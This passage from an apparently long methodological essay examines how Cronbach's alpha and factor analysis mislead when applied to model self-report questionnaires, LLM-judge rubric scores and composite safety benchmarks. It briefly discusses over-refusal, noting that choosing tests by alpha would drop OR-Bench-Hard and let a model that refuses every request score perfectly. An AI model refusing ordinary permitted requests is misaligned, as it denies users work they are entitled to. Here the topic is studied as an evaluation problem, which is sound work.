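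| Guardedness | caution, refusing unclear requests | 16 | .936 | .48 |
| Boldness | originality, confidence, opinions | 10 | .930 | .57 |
| Verbosity | disclaimers, preambles, offers of more help | 19 | .940 | .45 |

(The mean correlations follow from the alphas if the items are standardised.)

The same five factors appeared in the other 15 runs, with a Tucker's coefficient of at least .957 for each. But a confirmatory model in which each item loaded only on its own factor fitted those runs badly. Its CFI was .528, well below the minimum of .90 that Contreras had set in advance, though its RMSEA of .079 just met the limit of .08. Letting items load on other factors raised the CFI only to .646.

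Contreras points out that CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor grows. This probably explains part of the low CFI, since a version with only the six strongest items per factor had a CFI of .813. That is still below the minimum, so the five factors leave out much of what the items have in common.

### One total for all 100 items

Contreras scores the five factors separately and doesn't propose a total score. If a developer added up all 100 items anyway, alpha would not show that the total mixed five factors.

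We can calculate this from the table. If the items are standardised, the sum of the 29 Responsiveness items has a variance of 471. The sums for the other four factors have variances of 410, 131, 61 and 174. If the five factors were uncorrelated, the total would have a variance of 1,247, and

alpha = 100/99 × (1 − 100/1,247) = .93

The average correlation between items would be only .12, but with 100 items that is enough to produce an alpha of .93. Alpha would be the same whichever end of each factor the developer counted as good conduct.

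Some of the real factors are correlated, but Guardedness is nearly independent in the factor analysis, where its correlations with the other four factors are no stronger than .09. However, when scores are calculated by averaging the items, as a developer would do, Guardedness correlates at −.64 with Deference across the 25 models. The items' small loadings on other factors may explain the difference, because they add up when a scale has 16 or 26 items.

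Contreras published each model's five scores, so we can also estimate alpha from the actual correlations. If we score each scale in the direction of its name, alpha for the total is about .87.

### What Responsiveness measures

According to Contreras, Responsiveness draws on 11 of the 12 intended dimensions. The published list of its 29 items covers only seven, but that is still a wide range. Most of the items are about volunteering help, following instructions or stating answers with confidence, and the rest are about flattery, length, warmth and refusal.

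An alpha of .972 could mean that these are all parts of one broad trait. Developers train models to be good assistants, and a model with more of this training might adapt better, volunteer more and correct users more often.

Alternatively, models may differ in how favourably they describe themselves, which could affect their answers about otherwise unrelated kinds of conduct. Many of the items describe faults, such as not mentioning problems in work that a user is emotionally invested in. A model that presents itself as a helpful assistant would deny them all. Contreras suggests that training may lead a model to present itself this way without making it behave accordingly. Plisiecki and colleagues report related evidence from giving models 45 human questionnaires. One of these is an inventory of socially desirable responding, and its scores correlated at .91 (ignoring the sign) with the component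 that ran through the whole set.

The scoring key suggests another explanation. A model gets a high Responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 items, even though some of them are near opposites. For example, one item is about treating instructions as a starting point and another is about following them exactly as stated, and disagreeing with both raises the score. A model that tends to disagree with statements would do that, but it is hard to see why a responsive or boastful model would.

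The other scales have the same weakness. Contreras reverse-keyed about half the statements, but only relative to the twelve intended dimensions. In the final scales, disagreeing with any Responsiveness or Deference item raises the score on that scale, while agreeing with any Guardedness, Boldness or Verbosity item does so. A response bias like the one Meyer and colleagues found would therefore raise all five alphas. It would also make Responsiveness and Deference correlate positively with each other and negatively with the other three scales. Those three would correlate positively among themselves. All ten correlations between the published scores have the predicted signs. If a developer ignored the scoring key and added up the 100 raw answers, the total would measure little more than how much a model agrees, and its alpha would be about .97.

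Contreras accepts that a tendency to agree may have inflated the alphas. The same 25 models also answered the Big Five Inventory, where alpha for extraversion fell from .932 for the forward-keyed items alone to .167 with the reversed items included. Response bias can't fully explain the results, since by itself it would produce one factor instead of five. But it makes the alpha of .972 poor evidence for a broad trait.

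Deference has the highest alpha, .974, but its scores may be a poor measure of deference. Most of its 26 statements describe sensible conduct, such as re-examining the evidence when a user challenges an answer, and disagreeing with these statements counts as deferential. The models' average scores ranged only from 1.01 to 1.98, so every model agreed with most of the statements. Much of the difference between models may reflect how often they chose "strongly agree" rather than "agree".

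### Thirty runs are not thirty respondents

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that runs of one model share the same parameters and training, so treating them as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. For example, a researcher who ran 25 models 30 times each and counted the runs as 750 independent respondents would calculate a standard error of about .04 for a correlation near zero. With the 25 models as respondents, it is about .20.

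Contreras averaged each model's answers over the runs, then calculated the main alphas from the resulting 25 rows, one per model. Averaging is the right choice for describing differences between models, but it also removes most of the noise in single answers. A developer who gave each model the questionnaire only once could therefore expect somewhat lower alphas.

Contreras also calculated alpha within each model, using its 30 runs as the rows. Of these 125 values (25 models on five scales), more than half were negative and all but three were below .50. A scale can therefore have an alpha of .97 across models and close to zero across runs. The low alphas across runs are expected, because the model answered each item in a separate conversation and nothing connects the answers that share a run number.

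An advantage of the separate conversations is that they stop a model from matching its answers to earlier ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives such matching as a possible cause of very high consistency.

For the factor analysis, Contreras used 375 rows (25 models with 15 runs each) but gave each row a weight of 1/15, so that each model counted once. As a stricter check, Contreras averaged each model's runs and repeated the analysis on the resulting 25 rows. The factors were almost identical, with coefficients of at least .990.

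This deals with the repeated runs, but it leaves 25 models for 240 items. Even if answers to the 240 items were unrelated, about 1,400 of the 28,680 item pairs would correlate beyond ±.40 by chance. Factor analysis can group such items together, and a rule that keeps items with high loadings then favours them. Chance alone is unlikely to have produced average correlations of .45 to .59 within the scales, but it has probably raised both those correlations and the alphas.

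Testing the factors on the other 15 runs doesn't solve this problem, because those runs come from the same 25 models. If two unrelated tendencies happen to occur together in these models, they will occur together again whenever the same models answer. The alphas in the second half of the runs (.931 to .972) were nearly the same as in the first, which rules out only noise between runs.

Factor analysis can sometimes work with very few rows. Preacher and MacCallum (2002), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*, simulated small samples and found that it could recover the right factors if communalities were high, the model was nearly correct and there were few factors. They had in mind studies comparing the average scores of inbred strains, which are a little like averages over repeated runs of a model. Contreras's study has few factors, but it probably does not meet the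 other two conditions. The five factors explain only 31.2% of the variance in the 240 statements, and the confirmatory model fitted badly.

Related models reduce the effective sample size further. The three Claude models all scored between 1.4 and 1.7 standard deviations above average on both Responsiveness and Deference, so on those scales they add little more information than one model would. Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer each time, to test how much the factors depended on any one developer. In 13 of the 17 analyses, every factor had a coefficient of at least .90. The lowest coefficient was .611, for Verbosity when OpenAI's four models were left out.

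One of those four, GPT-5.4 Nano, scored 3.7 standard deviations below average on Verbosity and alone accounts for 58% of the variance in those scores. A single unusual model can have a large effect on alpha. If 24 models answered 19 items at random and one model's answers were three standard deviations lower on every item, alpha would be about .87.

### Other evidence about the same models

The 60 scenarios were a second way of measuring the twelve intended dimensions. If both formats measured the same traits, models that scored high on the statements should also have scored high on the scenarios. The average correlation between the two formats was −.07. A strong correlation was unlikely because each dimension had only five scenarios and its statements had often ended up in different factors. But an average this close to zero means that a model's rank depended on the format of the question.

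Contreras then compared the self-reports with behaviour. The 25 models answered 20 prompts five times each, giving 2,500 responses. In one prompt, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. In another, the user has decided to leave college with one semester to go. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on five statements, one per factor. Three language models also rated the responses, each covering all except those from its own developer's models.

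| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Corrected for unreliability | Human ratings and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .26 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | −.18 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.18 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .14 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .71 | .53 |

The mean correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Noisy ratings don't explain this, because people and judges agreed fairly well on most factors. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet self-reported Guardedness did not predict them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored two standard deviations below average on self-reported Guardedness, but the raters placed it slightly above average.

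Verbosity is a possible exception, though with 25 models even a correlation of .40 is uncertain. Self-reported Verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words in a model's responses.

These results are about validity and don't show how many traits each scale measures. But they mean a developer can't use Guardedness's alpha of .936 as evidence that the score measures how guarded a model is.

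The comparison has its own weaknesses. A single rating statement represented as many as 29 items. The Responsiveness statement was about whether the response fitted the user's specific situation, which has little to do with items about following instructions exactly. Contreras also took the prompts from an earlier set and reassigned them to the five factors. Prompts and ratings that matched the items more closely might have produced higher correlations.

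Self-reported Responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but at .18 with the human ratings, so a developer who compared the self-reports only with the judges would have reached a different conclusion about this factor. The difference was statistically significant (p = .04), but would not have been after correcting for tests of five factors. If the difference is real, the self-reports and the judges' ratings may reflect the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the difference, since the correlation with the judges rose to .67 when Contreras controlled for them.

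## Rubric scores given by language-model judges

When a judge scores a response on every line of a rubric, the scores can correlate because of the response or because of the judge, and alpha can't distinguish the two. The usual worry is a halo effect. For example, a judge that gives a response a high score for admitting uncertainty candidly might also give it a high score for keeping to the operator's rules, even though the response broke one.

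### How halo raises alpha

In version A of the invented scale, honesty and deference are unrelated. Suppose a judge mixes the score that a response deserves on each item with its overall impression, the average of the twelve deserved scores:

score given = (1 − w) × deserved score + w × average of the twelve deserved scores

With w = 0 there is no halo, and with w = 1 the judge gives the same score on every item.

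| Weight on overall impression (w) | Correlation within a trait | Correlation between traits | Second eigenvalue | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .60 | 0 | 4.0 | .82 |
| .50 | .80 | .50 | 2.0 | .95 |
| .75 | .93 | .83 | .67 | .99 |

Every response gets the same total in all three cases because the judge's mixing only moves points between items. Alpha rises from .82 to .99 even though the mixing adds no information about the responses and removes most of the information about how each response's honesty differs from its deference.

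With w = .75, the Kaiser rule and parallel analysis would both keep one factor, and omega hierarchical would be .94 if the loadings were equal. The responses still differ on two unrelated traits, so the single factor comes from how the judge scores them.

The totals are at least right in this example, but they would be wrong if the judge's impression depended on something irrelevant, as in the earlier example where the judge was more lenient on some responses than on others.

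### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of overlap in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. In the benchmark, a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. In this study, four judges compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then each gave an overall verdict.

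Alpha was about .90 or more for correctness, completeness and style. Yet most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above .93, a pattern the researchers call "factor collapse".

These results are compatible because Feuer and colleagues calculated a separate alpha for each criterion, using the questions as items. If the rows are the models being compared, as seems likely, an alpha of .90 for style means that models with good style scores on some questions tended to have them on others. This alpha doesn't show whether the judge distinguishes style from correctness. With 500 questions, an average correlation of only .018 between questions is enough to produce it. If a developer used the five criteria as items instead, and every pair correlated at .93, alpha would be .99.

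The researchers also propose an index of validity in which alpha has half the weight. Adding more questions of the same kind could therefore raise the index without making the criteria any more distinct.

They then tested how well the scores on the five criteria predicted the judge's overall verdict:

| Judge | Variance in the overall verdict explained by the five criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% |
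| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% |

Halo alone does not explain these results. If one impression determined all six scores, the five criteria should predict the verdict well. The results may differ partly because the table describes single verdicts, while the correlations above .93 seem to describe scores pooled over many questions, which removes most of the noise. Once the researchers converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the criteria explained at least 99.8% of the variance. They see this as a sign that rankings hide uncertainty. Better models also tend to be better on most criteria, so pooled scores could correlate strongly even if the judge showed little halo effect.

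One of the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was already dated when the study appeared, and the other three are at least a year older than current models.

### Newer judges

A more recent test had a different result. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, using a separate prompt for each criterion. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated the same summaries.

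The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha, to measure how closely each rater's scores on one criterion matched the same rater's scores on another. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when the scores are identical and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

| Rater | Average agreement between criteria |
|---|---|
| Experts | .05 |
| Qwen 3.5 | .06 |
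| Gemma 3 | .10 |
| Crowd workers | .45 |

By this measure, the judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but they grouped them differently. The experts' scores for consistency and fluency agreed at .43, while Gemma's agreed at −.42. A developer who ran a factor analysis on Gemma's scores could find several factors that don't match the experts'.

Krippendorff's alpha may also make the judges' criteria look more distinct than they are, because it falls when a judge scores one criterion lower on average than another, even if the judge ranks the summaries in the same order on both. Both judges scored fluency much lower than consistency. Such differences do not affect correlations or Cronbach's alpha.

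The crowd workers' ratings show that a respectable Cronbach's alpha does not guarantee agreement with experts. The workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, so the .45 is probably fairly close to a correlation. Four criteria that correlate at .45 have an alpha of .77. But the workers' agreement with the experts was only .02 on coherence and −.35 on consistency.

### The same coefficient without any errors

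Halo is only one reason alpha is a poor guide to a judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) compared a judge's KR-20 (alpha for yes/no items) with the KR-20 of error-free scores.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer included a random selection of them. Zhu replaced some of the missing claims with similar-looking sentences, and therefore knew the correct verdict on every claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims each answer contained and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers.

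The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present. KR-20 was .5223 for its verdicts and would have been .5231 if every verdict had been correct. A developer who took .52 as the judge's reliability would have rated a perfect judge almost the same.

The near match was partly luck. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 fell to .47 on average. The judge's real errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised KR-20 to .52. Errors that a judge repeats across the lines of one response can make its scores look more consistent.

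In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the responses differed. KR-20 was .01 when every response had the same chance of including a claim, and .68 when that chance varied between responses over a range of 80 percentage points.

Accuracy mattered less at realistic error rates. When responses were most varied, raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by .04, while raising it from zero to 30% lowered it by .46. KR-20 was almost the same with 10% errors (.451) as with 20% errors and more varied responses (.457).

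Zhu also says of the Arena-Hard Auto study that comparing judges' alphas on one benchmark is fairer than comparing them across benchmarks, because the judges score the same responses. But the judge with the highest alpha is not necessarily the most accurate, since clustered errors can raise alpha.

### Why one judge is not enough

KR-20 and alpha divide the variation in a table of scores among the responses, the items and a remainder. With one judge and one prompt, there is no variation between judges to measure. The table still contains the judge's errors, but they are mixed with the other sources of variation.

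A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that

score = what the response deserves on the item + the judge's impression of the response + noise

and that the three parts are unrelated. For two items, the covariance between one judge's scores is

covariance of the deserved scores + variance of the judge's impressions

The developer observes only the sum, so no calculation on that table can recover the two parts.

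A second judge can help, as described in the section on omega coefficients. If the two judges' impressions are unrelated, the covariance between the first judge's score on one item and the second judge's score on the other item contains only the deserved part. Subtracting this from the covariance between the first judge's own scores on the two items gives the variance due to the first judge's impressions.

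A developer can answer the same question with one judge by comparing its scores with reference scores. Zhu recommends calculating the coefficient on correct verdicts as well as on the judge's, at least for a subset of responses. A developer could also compare the correlations between criteria. If honesty and deference correlate at .50 in the judge's scores and at zero in the reference scores, the correlation comes from the judge.

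Reference scores also show where a judge goes wrong. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. Zhu could get error-free reference scores by counting claims in constructed answers. But people may disagree about whether a real response was honest, and then there are no error-free scores to compare the judge's scores with.

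### Correlated essay scores are not proof of halo

Good students tend to do well on several parts of an essay rubric, so even a perfect grader's scores on those parts would correlate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate halo from these real correlations, and preregistered the study's hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies. The average correlation between competencies ranged from .48 to .79 across the judges and was .64 in the human scores. These averages imply a standardised alpha of .82 to .95 for the judges and .90 for the humans. Sunkavalli points out that such correlations mostly reflect real ability and are not by themselves evidence of halo.

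To estimate halo, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the difficulty of the competency. The model's errors are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If a rater who scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency also tends to do so on the others, the errors correlate across competencies.

The correlation averaged .26 for the judges and .15 for trained human raters. The difference narrowly passed the preregistered margin of .10. However, the human raters had scored English essays on different rubrics, so the difference could have come from the material.

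Sunkavalli then had eleven judges score two sets of English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the raters together:

| Essay set | Judges' range | Judges' median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

On this like-for-like comparison, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater.

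The result depends heavily on whether the human raters and the judges are analysed together. The human raters had values of .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the judges, and .36 to .59 in the joint analysis. This may be because the eleven judges outnumber the two people, so the estimate of an essay's quality mostly follows the judges' scores. The joint analysis would then favour the judges by counting an impression they share as quality and a human rater's different impression as halo.

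Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and acknowledges running the second comparison only after seeing the first result. The study therefore doesn't establish that judges have less halo than people, though it undermines the claim that their correlated scores prove they have more.

The judges differed much more in severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge scored essays 219 points higher on average than the harshest. These differences don't affect the alpha calculated separately for each judge. But if a developer put several judges' scores in one table, with a row for each judge's scores on each essay, the harsh judges would have low scores on every competency and the lenient ones high scores, which alone would raise alpha.

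### Several judges and several prompts

When several judges score the same responses, researchers can estimate how much of the variation comes from the judges. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, differences between essays accounted for about 57% of the variance in total scores within a prompt, and differences in judges' severity accounted for 17%. Another 14% came from judges scoring particular essays higher or lower than their usual severity would predict. The effect of a judge's own impression of an essay would be included in this 14%.

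Judges can account for a much smaller share of the variance. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that they contributed only 0.2% when they marked exam answers with a detailed rubric, but that their scores diverged without it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found fairly high agreement on explicit signals such as refusal and weak agreement on cultural sensitivity, so a rubric line about whether the system refused may need less checking than one about whether it was respectful.

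A second judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested recent low-cost judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on nine human-labelled datasets. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

The researchers also looked at errors that a cheaper classifier, Jev, had made with high confidence. The language-model judges repeated 96% of those wrong verdicts, when independent errors would have led them to repeat about 50%. Two judges could therefore both reward polished prose on every line of a rubric. The correlation between one judge's honesty scores and the other's deference scores would then include this shared halo, and the subtraction described above would underestimate the halo.

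Getting the judges to agree isn't a solution either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people. It would make sense to have people score at least some of the responses, since they are less likely to share the judges' habits.

A judge's scores can also vary with its prompt. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimated how consistently judges scored when the wording of their instructions changed. Across the models, reliability was only .34 to .53 for the understandability of chatbot replies, but .70 to .87 for their naturalness, coherence and engagingness. Zhu warns that these coefficients also depend on how much the responses differ, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the judge is incapable.

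A developer learns much less from repeating the same prompt, because a judge can show the same halo effect each time. Position bias can be just as consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two with a test-retest reliability above .95 that chose the answer in one position more than 60% of the time, even though the researchers had shown every pair in both orders.

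### Scoring each criterion separately

If halo arises because a judge makes its scores more consistent with the ones it has just given, scoring each competency in a separate call should reduce it. Sunkavalli tested this on six low-cost judges. Median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved.

Some of the drop in the correlations may not be a real improvement. When a judge gives five scores in one call, random variation in how it processes the essay can affect all five. Scoring each criterion in a separate call makes this variation independent across scores, which lowers the correlations even if the judge applies the criteria no better.

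Even with separate calls, a judge can still form the same impression each time it reads the response. When Feuer and colleagues scored the Arena-Hard Auto criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models did not. The researchers concluded that scoring the criteria together had not caused the problems they found.

Accuracy seems to change little when a judge scores each criterion separately instead of scoring the whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods for three judges on nine sets of material, which gave 27 comparisons. Accuracy was roughly equal in sixteen, and seven were inconclusive. Of the four that showed a clear difference, two favored separate scoring and two favored scoring the whole rubric at once. Separate scoring needed almost five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

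If switching to separate calls reduces halo, alpha should fall. In the example at the start of this section, reducing the weight on the overall impression from .50 to .25 would lower alpha from .95 to .90. Choosing the scoring method with the higher alpha would therefore mean choosing the one with more halo.

### Edits that change one thing

A more direct test is to change one aspect of a response and check which scores change. Suppose a response deserves a 4 on all twelve items of the invented scale. An editor then removes its statements of uncertainty, so it deserves a 2 on the honesty items but still a 4 on the deference items. An accurate judge would lower only the honesty scores. The halo-prone judge with w = .50 would give 2.5 for honesty and 3.5 for deference. The total would be correct, but the lower deference scores would be evidence of the halo effect.

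This test can miss a halo effect that comes from something the edit leaves unchanged, such as writing style. The deference scores would stay the same, even though style was raising or lowering every score in the table. A developer would need a second judge or reference scores to detect it.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses edited sentences to test whether seven judges can tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits made the claim stronger or broader, for example by removing a hedge such as "may" or extending a result to another field. Others changed only the format, tone or word order. Three people labelled the edits without knowing which sentence was the original, and the researchers kept an edit only if a majority agreed that it had the intended effect.

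A judge that changes its verdict at random would look sensitive to real changes. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the judges at cut-offs where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another field | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the result | 37.9% |
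| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| Changing the word order (harmless) | 8.4% |
| Changing the format (harmless) | 2.9% |

On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of those edits, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, on 9.3%.

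A judge that misses four out of five removed hedges would be a poor judge of an item such as "tells the user when it is unsure". Its scores on that item could still correlate with its scores on the other honesty items, because something else in the responses may be influencing all of these scores.

These figures probably underestimate the judges somewhat. A judge may detect a change that is too small to alter its verdict, and the annotators may have misread some edits. The seven judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones could do better. More importantly for halo, the judges scored only one criterion, so the study shows how often they missed a relevant change but not whether the change also affected scores on other criteria that should have stayed the same.

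Edits have an advantage over existing human labels. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons. A judge could therefore agree with many of those votes by relying on surface features alone.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether the text of a rubric contains clues to the verdict, regardless of the response. A developer could check for this by keeping the response the same and reversing a line of the rubric, so that "keeps to the operator's rules" becomes "breaks the operator's rules". The verdict should reverse too.

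It is hard to edit a response so that only one thing changes. In an early batch, Chen and colleagues padded sentences with supposedly harmless phrases, but one of these, "as is well known", makes a new claim. They eventually excluded two types of edit because the annotators could not agree whether the meaning had changed. On a value-conformity rubric, removing a caveat could also break an operator's rule that requires caveats, and a good judge would then lower the scores on both items. People would have to check each edit against all twelve items before a developer could attribute the second drop to a halo effect.

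## Composite alignment scores built from test batteries

A developer can also give a system a battery of tests, each with its own prompts and scoring method, and average the results into one alignment score. Whether alpha matters for this score depends on whether the tests form a scale or an index.

### Scales and indexes

The items of a scale are effects of one trait. If a system becomes more honest, its scores on all six honesty items should go up, which is why the items correlate. In an index, the parts define the total. For example, sociologists may build an index of social status from income and schooling. A pay rise increases someone's score on this index without changing their schooling. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give the example of the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's condition by adding up five distinct signs that need not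 correlate.

The parts of an index need not correlate, so alpha does not show how good an index is. If a developer treats version A of the invented scale as an index with two parts, the honesty total and the deference total, alpha for the two parts is 0 because the totals are uncorrelated. But each total has a reliability of .90, and so does their sum. A developer has to estimate the reliability of each part separately to find out how precise an index is.

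Using alpha to choose the parts of an index can ruin it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated how 134 language models did on eight safety benchmarks. Two of these, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and they correlated at .89. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. It correlated with the other two at between −.67 and −.77, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones.

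These correlations imply an alpha of about −.87 for the three tests together, and .94 without OR-Bench-Hard. A developer who chose tests to maximise alpha would therefore drop OR-Bench-Hard, the only one that penalises excessive refusal, and a system that refused every request would then get a perfect score.

### What the weights decide

If every item measures the same trait about equally well, changing the weights hardly changes what the total means. In an index, the weights are part of the definition, so one that counts honesty three times as much as deference measures something different from one that counts them equally. Correlations can't show which weighting is right, so a developer has to justify the choice on other grounds, such as how much harm each kind of failure would do in the system's intended use.

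Weights can also be unintentional. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours in six categories. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and a model's pass rate is the share of scenarios where it scored at least 4. Each category's weight in the pass rate therefore depends on how many scenarios it has. Non-Manipulation has 239 (26%) and Robustness, which includes resisting jailbreaks, has 75 (8%).

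Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three, but it counts least toward the composite score. Petrova and Burden link the large number of Non-Manipulation scenarios to the variety of tactics that models must resist. That variety is a good reason to test manipulation thoroughly, but not necessarily to give it three times the weight of robustness.

A category also affects the ranking more when the models differ more on it. The best and worst models were 2.46 points apart on Non-Manipulation and .80 apart on Corrigibility, which has 103 scenarios. If the overall score is the mean over all scenarios, Non-Manipulation can add up to .65 points to the gap between two models, and Corrigibility at most .09. A developer who cares most about corrigibility would learn little about it from this ranking.

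### A factor analysis of refusals

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had better grounds than alpha for concluding, in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, that safety is "primarily unidimensional". They used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages covering 18 kinds of harm. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers were safe. In a factor analysis of the safe and unsafe responses, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second.

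They also checked whether the kinds of harm formed smaller factors. After they accounted for each model's overall safety, the average correlation was .027 between prompts about the same kind of harm and .004 between prompts about different kinds. There is therefore little sign of a separate trait for each kind of harm, and a model that refuses to help with theft will usually refuse to help with weapons too.

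But a large ratio between eigenvalues does not require a single trait. In a long test with half its items on each of two traits that correlate at φ, the ratio is roughly

first eigenvalue / second eigenvalue = (1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

Two traits that correlate at .76 would give the ratio of 7.37 that Zhang and colleagues found. Their minimum ratio for treating the test as one-dimensional was 3, which two traits that correlate at only .50 would reach. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

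Zhang and colleagues' 61 model configurations are less varied than that number suggests, because they come from 16 models from five companies, most of them run at four different sampling settings. The difference in estimated safety between two settings of the same model was about a tenth of the difference between two models with similar rates of unsafe answers. The researchers repeated their main analysis with one configuration per model and got almost the same ranking, but this check did not cover the eigenvalues.

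Sixteen of the configurations are versions of Grok, whose rates of unsafe answers ran from 5.3% to 28.1%. No configuration from another company exceeded 11.8%. If a few versions of Grok fail on many prompts that almost every other model refuses, those prompts will correlate with each other whatever they are about. Much of the first eigenvalue may therefore come from the gap between Grok and the rest.

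The columns are even narrower, since each one records a response to a supposedly harmful request. The table doesn't show whether a model is honest, follows an operator's rules or answers harmless questions. Some of the prompts aren't harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that refuses such prompts can look as safe as one that refuses only dangerous ones.

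The result supports a narrower claim: among these 16 models, those that refuse one kind of harmful request more often also tend to refuse other kinds more often. It is not evidence that a score combining refusal with honesty or deference measures one trait.

### Adding tests of other behaviour

A single factor did not fit the eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, which cover more than refusal. It explained 47% of the variance, with an RMSEA of .32. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% and had a CFI of .97. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (r = .01).

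The number of factors is uncertain, because another version of parallel analysis kept only two instead of three. The factor names are uncertain too, because the factors line up with how the benchmarks score responses and could partly reflect those scoring methods. Language models judge all four tests on the refusal factor, while both tests on the contextual-harm factor use string matching. The truthfulness factor combines TruthfulQA with a test of refusing harmful requests, and other kinds of automatic scorer mark both.

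Desai and colleagues correlated models' rankings on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared scoring format was a stronger predictor of the correlation between two benchmarks than a shared subject, with a coefficient of .275 against .138. A developer who has language models judge every test in a battery could therefore get a higher alpha than one who mixes formats, even if both batteries cover the same traits.

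Scoring format is unlikely to explain the opposition between refusal and over-refusal, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used language-model judges to score both. Desai and colleagues found the same opposition. They compared how well one trait or two predicted models' answers to individual items, and among pairs of subjects, using two traits improved prediction most for refusal and over-refusal.

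### Coverage and false failures

Mis-Align Bench, which Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?*, combines safety, values and cultural norms. Its dataset pairs prompts with responses. An aligned response satisfies all three dimensions, and a misaligned one violates at least one of them. The benchmark reports three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of misaligned outputs that the automated checks flag.
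- **False Failure Rate** is the share of aligned outputs that they flag by mistake.
- **Alignment Score** is the harmonic mean of Coverage and 1 minus the False Failure Rate. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either number is low.

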